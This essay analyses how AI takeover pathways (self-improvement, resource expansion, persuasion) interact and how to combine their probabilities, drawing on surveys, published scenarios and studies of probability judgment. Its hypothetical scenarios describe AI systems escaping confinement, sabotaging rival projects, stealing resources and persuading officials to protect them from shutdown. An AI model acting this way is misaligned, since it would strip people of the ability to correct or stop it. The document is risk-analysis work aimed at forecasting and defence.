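# How AI takeover scenarios interact, and how to estimate their combined likelihood

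## What the takeover pathways are and what a combined probability means

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems with goals that humans would reject make the most important decisions about the future, and humans cannot reverse this. A pathway is one causal route to that outcome. The combined probability is the chance that at least one pathway ends in takeover by a stated date.

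In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. "Seizing" suggests a sudden event, which is what most of the older literature describes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these sudden scenarios with a slow one, in which small improvements in AI gradually reduce human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Writers divide the routes to takeover in different ways, but three recur: rapid self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion.

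### Three pathways

Rapid self-improvement means that AI speeds up the making of better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He was on the whole hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell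 us how to keep it under control", and the takeover pathway covers cases where that condition fails.

Resource expansion means that AI systems gain money, computing power, industrial capacity or copies of themselves until people can no longer match them or switch them off. They might do so by trade, by theft, or because companies hand them assets to manage. People disagree about how much they would need. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) is a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the comments, one reader disputed that a team with a billion-dollar budget must become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The reader argued that controlling a well-chosen fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and that a project could steal what it did not produce. The AI researcher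 Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. If he is right, an AI system can gain control through wealth only if it can also keep that wealth.

Persuasion means that an AI gets people to grant it power, or not to resist when it takes power. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists social manipulation, cyberwarfare, and biological warfare among the "crucial capabilities" that could make a system dangerous even if it were unremarkable at everything else. An AI system could persuade people to release it from confinement. Sotala also gives reasons why people might release one without being persuaded, including competitive pressure, ethical conviction, misplaced confidence in its safety, and desperation.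 He also describes a system that officially only advises a corporation. Because its advice has never been wrong, nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so the system runs the company while still formally confined.

In one of Sotala's example scenarios, Google begins to follow the recommendations of a strategic adviser AI and becomes too powerful for society to check, while code the AI wrote secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. A forecaster could classify this scenario as persuasion, because managers took the AI's advice, or as resource expansion, because the AI acted through a vast company, but putting it in both categories would count it twice.

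The self-improvement argument is older than Good's paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, records that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and that Good first described the explosion in 1959. A persistent objection to the argument concerns speed. Grace asked why intelligence should explode when money, which people also reinvest to make more, grows at a steady exponential rate. A reader answered that a mind improving its own architecture is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would itself look explosive to someone from a premodern economy. Grace added that, until an AI system does most of its own improving, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must then be advancing at a similar pace, leaving the leader less room to pull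 ahead.

### Why one system might follow several pathways

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered a reason why AI systems would seek more intelligence, resources or influence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. The drives don't require malice, and Omohundro concluded that giving a system harmless goals does not guarantee that it will be harmless.

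In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People fill out tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. In Bostrom's extreme example, an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

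Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition, which motivate two of the three pathways. Persuasion is not on the list, but it is an obvious means to several of the goals that are, especially self-preservation. If a system has far-reaching goals that people would reject, all three pathways become more likely. This common cause matters a good deal when estimating their combined probability.

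Bostrom stated several limits of the thesis. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence. One that competes with equally powerful agents may find expansion not worth the effort. And an observer who knows that an agent has reason to gather resources cannot infer from that how it will gather them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) likewise present dangerous power-seeking as a likely result "under certain assumptions". Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect a link between the pathways, but it does not provide an estimate of how strong the link is.

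### How much advantage is enough

An AI system that seeks power may not gain enough to take over. Bostrom calls having enough a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". In the standard story, an AI system cooperates with people until superintelligence gives it this advantage.

Sotala thinks this threshold is too high for anyone who cares about catastrophe in general. He defines a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious harm to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI system that caused a pandemic on that scale and was then shut down would have had a major strategic advantage without taking over. The probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore separate from the probability of an AI takeover, and is likely to be higher.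 But Sotala points out that a catastrophe short of takeover could disrupt institutions and make coordination harder, which would weaken opposition to the next out-of-control system.

He also questions the assumption that a system would wait. Suppose two AI systems could each gain a decisive advantage by preparing for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall odds are best, even if those odds are slim. So the probability that a system attempts a takeover and the probability that the attempt succeeds both depend on which other systems exist.

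### Two delays and one commuter

An everyday example introduces the terms for describing such connections. Suppose a commuter takes a train and then a bus, and over 100 working days the train is late on 20 and the bus is late on 20. Each delay has a marginal probability of 20%, which is its overall chance, averaged over all other circumstances.

She wants to know how often at least one of them is late, which she can't work out from the two marginal figures alone. Suppose both are late on 10 of the 100 days, so the joint probability, the chance that both events happen, is 10%. Adding 20 and 20 counts those 10 days twice, so she meets at least one delay on 40 − 10 = 30 days. The conditional probability of a late bus given a late train is 10 days out of 20, or 50%. Given a punctual train, it is 10 days out of 80, or 12.5%. The delays are dependent, because learning about the train changes how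 likely she should think a late bus is. Two events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the delays were independent, the bus would be late on 20% of days whether or not the train was late. Both would then be late on 4 days, and she would meet at least one delay on 36.

The same two marginal figures also allow more extreme cases. If snow causes every delay and always stops both services, all the bad days coincide and there are only 20. If the bus is late only when a punctual train delivers a crowd to the stop, the delays never coincide and there are 40 bad days.

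| How the delays relate | Days with both late | Days with at least one late |
|---|---|---|
| Snow causes both | 20 | 20 |
| Partly linked | 10 | 30 |
| Independent | 4 | 36 |
| Never on the same day | 0 | 40 |

### Why three figures do not make a total

A forecaster may assign separate probabilities to AI takeover through self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion. The probability of takeover through at least one of these pathways could be as low as the largest of the three or as high as their sum, depending on how much the pathways overlap.

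Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. His argument is about the size of the damage, not its probability, and it concerns a world where no single actor dominates, which excludes takeover. The chance of at least one takeover can never exceed the sum of the pathways' marginal probabilities, because each marginal probability already includes the cases in which another pathway helped. It can exceed the sum of estimates that exclude those cases. For example, someone who estimates the chance that an AI system takes over by persuasion without ever gaining wealth, and then the chance that it takes over by wealth without persuading anybody, has missed every case in which it needed both. Bales warns of the opposite mistake, attributing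 the same harm to two factors.

The commuter could settle her question by keeping a diary, but there have been no AI takeovers to record. Writing about information retrieval, Good listed estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred among the main difficulties of his subject.

Historical analogies for AI takeover are loose and disputed. A reader in Grace's discussion proposed the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests in America as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire with a few hundred men, and the reader thought two such victories did not look like a fluke. Others replied that the Spanish took leaders hostage, carried diseases to which they were immune, and attracted many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find human allies too. That is a fair reply, but it makes the precedent less useful for measurement.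 Weapons, disease and alliances worked together, so we cannot tell how often any one of them would have been enough. The two conquests also cannot be counted as independent trials, because they relied on much the same advantages.

Some uses of threat modelling don't require a combined probability. Bales compares his work to NASA's planning for space missions, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve study or precautions, without trying to prove that any will occur. But a government deciding whether to permit the training of a more powerful system, or a company deciding whether to release one, has to weigh the total risk against the expected benefits, and it can't determine the total risk from a list of plausible failures.

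A funder choosing between defences also needs to know how the pathways are linked. Suppose the railway makes the commuter's train punctual every day. If snow caused both delays, she still has 20 bad days, because the bus is late whenever it snows. If the delays were independent, her bad days fall from 36 to 20. If crowds from punctual trains were delaying the bus, her bad days fall from 40 to only about 25, because the stop now fills up more often. A funder who knows only the probability of takeover by AI persuasion likewise can't tell how much a defence against it would lower the total probability of takeover.

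## Defining takeover and dividing it into pathways

An estimate of the combined probability needs a definition of takeover, a date and a list of pathways. Two forecasters who agree about how AI will develop can still give different totals if they choose these differently.

### What counts as takeover

In a 2021 comparison of published takeover stories, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin used a looser definition of AI takeover, which does not require the outcome to be irreversible. Under it, a takeover that people reversed after five years would count. The stricter definition excludes such cases, so it gives a lower probability.

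*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead distinguishes human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though people may survive. Disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may remain numerous and prosperous. These outcomes can overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each one as if they were independent.

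Takeover is not the same as any of the three. An AI attack that killed everyone and also destroyed the attacker would be extinction without takeover, because no AI system would be left to decide anything. If people lived comfortably but could never overrule the AI systems, that would be takeover without extinction or collapse. A dictator's permanent rule through obedient AI systems is harder to classify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts an unshakable totalitarian regime as an existential risk, but this regime would not be an AI takeover, because the AI systems would serve a human's goals. Whether it would count as human disempowerment depends on whose influence matters, which Sienicki and Sienicki leave for each assessment to specify.

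Some invented figures show how much the definition can matter. Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 75 end in one of these ways:

| Kind of future | Futures | AI takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems permanently rule over living people | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| AI systems seize control and kill everyone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A war between human states, fought with AI-designed weapons, kills everyone | 15 | 0 | 15 |
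| AI failures cause an irreversible collapse with some survivors | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 50 | 35 |

The chance of takeover is 5%, the chance of extinction is 3.5%, and the chance of some existential catastrophe is 7.5%. Quoting 7.5% as the chance of takeover would overstate it by half.

To show that a takeover would be permanent, a forecaster has to explain why people could not take control back, as well as how AI systems would gain it. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will. People who delegate decisions have not lost control if they can still change the arrangement.

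### Fixing the date

A slow takeover is harder to date than a sudden one. In a story by Paul Christiano, companies and governments deploy AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as a fall in reported crime, instead of what people want. The systems' goals gradually gain influence at the expense of human goals. Clarke and Martin could not find a discrete point at which this process becomes irreversible. A forecaster estimating the probability of takeover by 2050 must therefore decide whether to count a future in which the process is well under way by then but nobody notices until 2070.

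One workable convention dates a takeover from the moment people can no longer realistically reverse it, whether or not they know this. It suits a forecast about what will happen, but observers may be unable to tell whether the forecast was right when its deadline arrives. A forecaster who wants a checkable prediction would have to choose a visible sign, such as a government's failure to enforce a shutdown order, which may appear years before or after the takeover.

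The estimates for all the pathways also need the same end date. If one expert gives a 3% chance of takeover by persuasion before 2040 and another gives a 4% chance of takeover by self-improvement before 2100, the first estimate leaves out six decades that the second covers.

### Ways of dividing the scenarios

Clarke and Martin sorted seven well-known takeover stories by the speed of AI progress, the number of AI systems that take over, and the kind of misalignment involved. They distinguished outer misalignment, in which the training objective rewards the wrong behaviour, from inner misalignment, in which a system ends up with a different goal from that objective. In the classic story, sometimes called "brain in a box", one system suddenly becomes superintelligent, whereas in Christiano's story many systems improve slowly.

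This scheme helps expose assumptions. Slow progress, for instance, does not guarantee that power will remain divided, because one project might turn a modest lead into a decisive advantage. It is less useful for deciding which pathway a takeover followed. In the "flash economy", a story by Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months, run whole industries, and influence the news to keep people content. The story contains self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion, but Clarke and Martin's variables record only that it is fast, involves several systems, and begins with a badly chosen training objective. Speed and outer misalignment are also matters of degree, and Clarke and Martin doubted that the difference between inner and outer misalignment would matter much in practice once a superintelligent system could seize control.

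Sotala pays more attention to how an AI system gains power. He lists sources of capability separately from the ways a system could become free to act, and builds scenarios by combining entries from the lists. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many escaped systems attack early to pre-empt rivals. They do catastrophic damage, but people eventually contain them, so there is no takeover. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. This is a takeover if people can no longer undo it, even though Sotala assigns it only a major strategic advantage, not a decisive one.

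Classifying pathways by means helps people choose defences because it identifies particular weaknesses. Laboratories can guard against escape, for instance, and banks against theft. But one means can serve several purposes. Sotala lists social manipulation both as a dangerous capability and as a method of escape. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, an earlier post (Sotala, 2016), describes four routes to a decisive advantage and states that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI system that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

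Hendrycks and his co-authors classify AI disasters by cause. Their categories are malicious use, which is intentional; an AI race, in which competition pushes people to take risks; organizational failures, which are accidental; and rogue AIs, where the cause lies in the system itself. A regulator can use these categories to decide whom to hold responsible. They are less suitable for adding up probabilities, because one scenario can fall into several categories. In one of the paper's examples, a company in a race spends less on security, someone leaks its AI system, and a malicious user gets hold of it, so the scenario belongs in three of the four categories. The categories also include disasters that are not takeovers, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered virus.

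Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could happen. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until a shock triggers an unrecoverable collapse. Her example, set in 2035, combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic instability and a loss of trust, and the catastrophe begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The distinction is a useful check for a forecaster who has listed only sudden events. But the two can overlap, and Kasirzadeh treats them as complementary. The accumulative scenario also ends with a sudden shock, and an AI system might cause a decisive event in a society already weakened by years of smaller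 failures. Her 2035 scenario would count as a takeover only if AI systems ended up in control after the collapse.

One response to this overlap is to give up on exclusive categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether humans or AI systems caused it, and whether one agent or several took part. This preserves more information, but six of the dimensions have two possible values and the seventh has three, which makes 192 combinations, too many for anyone to give each a considered probability.

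For estimating a combined probability, the categories must cover every takeover without overlapping. The published schemes were mostly built for other purposes and do not meet both conditions as they stand.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers which scenarios they found most likely. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%. The organisers, who published a summary in 2021, asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then to give the probability that it had come about in each of these ways:

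| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Several AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, cause humans to die out or lose all influence |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue measurable targets, and humans permanently lose some influence |
| War | Humans fight a war, made worse by AI, that causes an existential catastrophe |
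| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI and causes an existential catastrophe |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". Clarke and Martin later combined the answers and found that the first three scenarios, which they regarded as takeovers, made up 49% of the risk on average. War and misuse made up 26%, and "other" made up 25%.

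Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar across scenarios. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. Half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario lay between 5% and 20%. Respondents also reported fairly low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty).

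These figures are all conditional probabilities, so they describe how the risk divides, not how large it is. If takeover makes up 49% of AI existential risk, its probability is 4.9% if the total risk is 10%, and about 1% if the total is 2%. A scenario's share can therefore fall without the scenario becoming less likely. About 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, and the organisers suggested that they may have come to think other catastrophes would happen first.

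The categories also overlap. If a criminal deliberately releases an AI system that then takes over the world, the case is both misuse and superintelligence. The organisers excluded some overlaps, for example by telling respondents to leave out of "easy-to-measure goals" any case in which one of the first two scenarios also occurred. They acknowledged problems with mutual exclusivity and advised readers to treat the results cautiously. Even the 49% for takeover may include outcomes that are not takeover, because the easy-to-measure-goals scenario required humans to lose only *some* influence permanently, and people who keep a good deal of influence may still make the most important decisions.

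The definition was also unusually wide, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050, in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI system would have prevented it. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this.

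The respondents answered six years ago, before most of the systems that people worry about today existed, so their answers are poor evidence of what researchers believe now. The answers are more useful for showing that specialists, given a list of the most prominent scenarios, did not think it covered everything.

### Why a longer list raises the total

The way a forecaster words the list can change the probabilities even if the event stays the same. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event usually seems more likely when its description names specific possibilities. For example, people tend to judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same. Psychologists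 call this the unpacking effect.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested it by giving 59 doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add to 100%.

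Doctors given the short list assigned "none of the above" an average of 50%. The long list named some of the diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered, and doctors given that list assigned those diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%. The extra probability came from the two diagnoses on both lists, with gastroenteritis falling from 31% to 16%.

In a second experiment, the researchers described a man who had had a heart attack to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv. They asked each doctor to judge the probability of only one of four outcomes, so the answers did not have to add up to 100%. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Only one of these could happen, but the figures added up to 164%. When the researchers used only two outcomes,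 the total was 99%. One group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying there.

The Tel Aviv experiment more closely resembles a common way of estimating AI risk, in which one specialist estimates the probability of takeover by self-improvement, another by resource expansion, and a third by persuasion. Each concentrates on one vivid possibility, and nobody checks the sum. If a fourth specialist then estimates the probability of takeover by cyberattack, which the other three had already included, the sum will probably rise without any new evidence. The doctors' estimates also show that expertise does not reliably prevent this error.

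This doesn't mean the shorter list is always more accurate. In the heart attack experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues could compare the answers with published frequencies, and every group's estimate was too high. They had no such check on the Stanford doctors, some of whom may have forgotten appendicitis until they saw it listed. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories, as long as people compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail. A takeover forecaster can follow this advice by estimating the total first, then estimating each pathway separately, and investigating any difference between the two results. With no record of past takeovers, the forecaster can't tell from the difference alone which figure to change.

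### What happens when the list is too short

A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by treating a list of known pathways as complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and other specific causes, plus one for "all other problems". Experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch, and some of them worked from a diagram with several major branches missing. They should have assigned the missing branches' failures to "all other problems", but the mechanics, like a group of students, largely failed to account for the omissions. Splitting a branch into two also made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict.

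Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, likewise report that when researchers remove branches from a fault tree, people do not transfer the full probability of those branches to "all other". A residual category is therefore necessary, but people will probably assign it too little probability. This makes the 20% median for "other" in the 2020 survey more striking, since respondents gave their largest share to a category that people usually underestimate. However, some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and at least a few were variations on the named ones, so part of the "other" share belonged in the named categories.

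A larger residual means a higher total. Suppose a forecaster estimates an 8% probability of takeover by one of the listed pathways and believes the list covers three-quarters of all takeover risk. The total is then 8% ÷ 0.75, or about 10.7%. If the list covers only half, the total is 16%. A forecaster who leaves out the residual assumes, perhaps without noticing, that nobody will ever discover another pathway.

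### Counting a mixed case once

In one hypothetical scenario, a company's AI system redesigns its own training and becomes exceptionally good at trading. It earns billions through accounts it controls, then uses the money and good advice to win over officials. They give it legal protection against being switched off and put it in charge of essential services. By the time other officials object, nobody can remove it.

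This is one takeover, but it involves self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion. Suppose 12 futures out of 1,000 end in takeover. Six follow this mixed story, and each pathway also succeeds alone in two. The sum then depends on how the forecaster sorts them:

| Counting rule | Self-improvement | Resource expansion | Persuasion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pathway that played a part | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
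| Only pathways that succeeded alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| First step without which takeover fails | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Last step without which takeover fails | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

The first rule counts each mixed future three times, and the second leaves it out. The other two put the mixed futures in different categories, but both give the correct total because each counts every takeover exactly once.

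The first-step rule is a convenient default. To apply it, the forecaster asks whether the AI system would still have taken over by the stated date if the earliest pathway step in the story had failed. In this story, without self-improvement, the system would have traded no better than its competitors and could not have afforded its campaign, so the case belongs under self-improvement. If instead the company had already given the system billions to manage, and its existing abilities were enough to win over the officials, the self-improvement made no difference and the case belongs under resource expansion.

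The rule needs a few additions. The test should apply only to steps within the pathways. Otherwise every takeover might be assigned to flawed training, which may come first and be essential in all of them but is a common cause and not a pathway. If a system could have stolen money had it failed to earn it, and bribed officials had it failed to persuade them, perhaps no single step was essential. The forecaster can assign such a case to the earliest step that actually contributed. Slow takeovers made up of thousands of small concessions may have no identifiable first step, and they fit better in their own category.

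Besides the label, the forecaster should record every pathway that each takeover needed. In the example, the first-step rule puts only two futures under persuasion, but a perfect defence against persuasion would prevent eight takeovers, because the mixed futures also depend on winning over officials. The forecaster can then use the labels to calculate the total and the lists of pathways to compare defences.

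## How one pathway changes the chances of another

After listing the pathways, a forecaster should map how each one affects the others before estimating any probabilities. A probability of takeover by persuasion means little until we know whether the AI systems doing the persuading are already rich or have already redesigned themselves. Chin maps each catastrophic risk as a causal route from its source to the harm, which helps people see where a safeguard could interrupt it, but a map of takeover also needs to show how the routes affect one another.

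### Five kinds of link

Five kinds of link are worth separating, because they differ in what happens to the other pathways when somebody blocks one.

A common cause is a condition that raises the chance of several pathways. Examples include a flaw in training that gives AI systems power-seeking goals, and competition between developers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition often causes harm indirectly, by leading companies to test less, give their systems wider access, or refuse to coordinate. Any of these could help an AI system on any pathway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, likewise discusses race dynamics and collective action problems separately from misuse, misalignment and systemic risks.

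An enabling link exists when partial success on one pathway makes another more likely to succeed, as when an AI system spends its earnings on computing power. This can look like a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the two in infrastructure, where several services may fail because they share a weakness, or one failing service may bring down the next. Suppose a hospital and its payment provider both go offline. If they both run the same faulty AI model, repairing the provider won't fix the hospital. Repairing the provider solves both problems if the hospital stopped because nobody was processing its payments.

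Substitution occurs when a system blocked on one pathway tries another. The idea comes from a problem in programming AI behaviour. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how, when a designer bans one strategy, the AI will often pick another that is as close as possible to the banned one and perhaps just as dangerous. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *nearest unblocked* strategy gives the example of an AI told to make people happy. If the programmer sees it planning to give everyone heroin and adds a penalty for heroin, it may next plan to use a similar drug that the penalty doesn't cover.

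If an AI's attempt at theft is blocked, the closest substitute is probably another kind of theft, so a single defence may leave even its own pathway open. The AI might also ask people for money. Sotala concluded that people have to deal with every pathway, not just one. How much substitution to expect depends on what the defence does to the system. The AI can try something else if a bank only rejects its fraudulent transfer, but if the bank reports the attempt and the developer shuts the system down, that system loses all its pathways.

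Pre-emption happens when one pathway succeeds, or people stop it, before another can finish. An AI-run company on course to control the economy by 2050 will not get there if a different system seizes power in 2035. A forecast that counts only what actually happens will give the slow pathway a low probability, although it might have succeeded if left alone. Preventing the 2035 takeover means the company could still succeed, so the total risk falls by less than the probability of the fast takeover.

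Finally, several pathways may depend on shared defences that fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. But if the safeguards always fail on the same occasions, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one safeguard.

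In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, with notable variation. One condition is unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe. Another is an extreme or sudden rise in capability, which may defeat techniques that worked on weaker systems. Rapid self-improvement could therefore disable defences against the other pathways.

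A less reliable safeguard can be the better one to add if it fails on different occasions from the existing one. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails on exactly the same occasions leaves the risk at 10%, while adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time cuts it to 3%.

### Self-improvement and resources

Self-improvement should help an AI system acquire resources. A more capable system can do more valuable work, manage a company better, or find security flaws that let it steal. Sotala also describes a hardware overhang, in which computers have become more powerful than existing software can exploit. Someone who then discovered an algorithm for general intelligence could run thousands or millions of AI systems on cheap existing machines. Self-improvement might also lead to greater industrial capacity. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence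 Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists races to grab resources in space among the consequences.

In the other direction, resources can relieve the limits on self-improvement. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

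- In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI systems on the same chips.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which can run more or larger AI systems.
- In the chip-production loop, AI systems help to build and run the factories that make chips, so there are more chips to run AI systems on.

The software loop could run quickly inside one company, since new algorithms don't require new factories. The hardware loops are slower and depend on suppliers in several countries, which gives more people a chance to notice and object. Hardware loops could also keep progress accelerating after software improvements had run out.

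How much a self-improving system needs more chips depends on the returns to software research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the AI systems doing the research as a population of digital researchers. When the population doubles, the extra research makes the software more efficient, so the same chips can run more researchers. Growth speeds up until it meets some other limit if each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and fades if it leads to less than one.

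Suppose each doubling of the population leads to only half of a further doubling. One initial doubling then produces 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings, and the population stops growing at four times its original size. To grow further, the system needs more chips, and doubling the number of chips would again lead to two doublings of the population. In this case, an AI system could not improve itself very far without also expanding its resources. If each doubling led to more than one further doubling, the system could improve itself first and acquire the chips later.

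According to 80,000 Hours, estimates based on past research into algorithms leave both possibilities open, with a good chance that the true value is above one. Allowing for the other constraints, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten. Three years of progress in one would still leave governments and rival companies some time to react.

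At the fast end of this range, pre-emption becomes important, because a system that could take over within months of improving itself would have little reason to spend decades building up a business. At the slow end, the two pathways are more likely to work together. In a follow-up to the 2021 comparison of takeover stories, Martin, with Clarke's help, looked at how capable the AI systems had to be in each story. A system that starts with nothing and provokes immediate opposition has to be supremely capable, but it can be much less capable if companies have already given it factories, drones and large sums of money. Resource expansion might therefore contribute to a takeover, by lowering the capability required, long before it gave AI systems control of most of the economy.

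Gaining resources doesn't always help, however. Sienicki and Sienicki derive a limited result: if a system gains options without giving anything up, and nothing else changes, the value of its best available plan can't fall. Real acquisitions rarely meet those conditions, because they take time and may provoke people to respond. A system that improved its own software might attract less attention than one buying power stations.

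### Self-improvement and persuasion

A more capable AI system would probably be more persuasive, if only because people would have good reason to follow its better advice. It is less clear how persuasive such a system could become. The discussion of Martin's post includes the views that people are easy to manipulate under certain conditions and that persuasion tools may have hard limits. Even a perfect argument may fail if the person who hears it can't act without the consent of colleagues who haven't heard it.

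Self-improvement could also make persuasion easier without making the system any better at it. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Officials who have a week for a decision that once took a year will have less time to check the advice they receive, and may turn to AI systems for more of it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem by comparing the time between important changes in deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess each change and respond. When changes come faster than people can respond, safeguards may fall behind. But developers can delay a release, and existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

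Progress in AI may also strengthen people's defences. Better systems could check claims, find security flaws before attackers do, and improve the testing of other systems. Forethought counts better collective decision-making among the opportunities of the period, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that nobody can assume in advance whether recursive improvement will increase the danger more than it strengthens the defences. Much depends on whether people can trust the AI systems they use for defence. If the system that checks an official's briefing has the same hidden goals as the system that wrote it, progress makes both better at pursuing those goals.

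Persuasion could help self-improvement in turn. An AI system might persuade its developer to give it more computing power or accept its proposed changes to its own training, or persuade legislators to relax the rules on automated research. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that recursive improvement can happen in a research organisation where people, AI systems and automated tests each do part of the work, not only in a program that rewrites its own code. Persuasion could speed up the process whenever a person has to approve the next step, but that person could also refuse. A laboratory that had automated its research completely would have few people to persuade, so this link probably matters most in the early stages.

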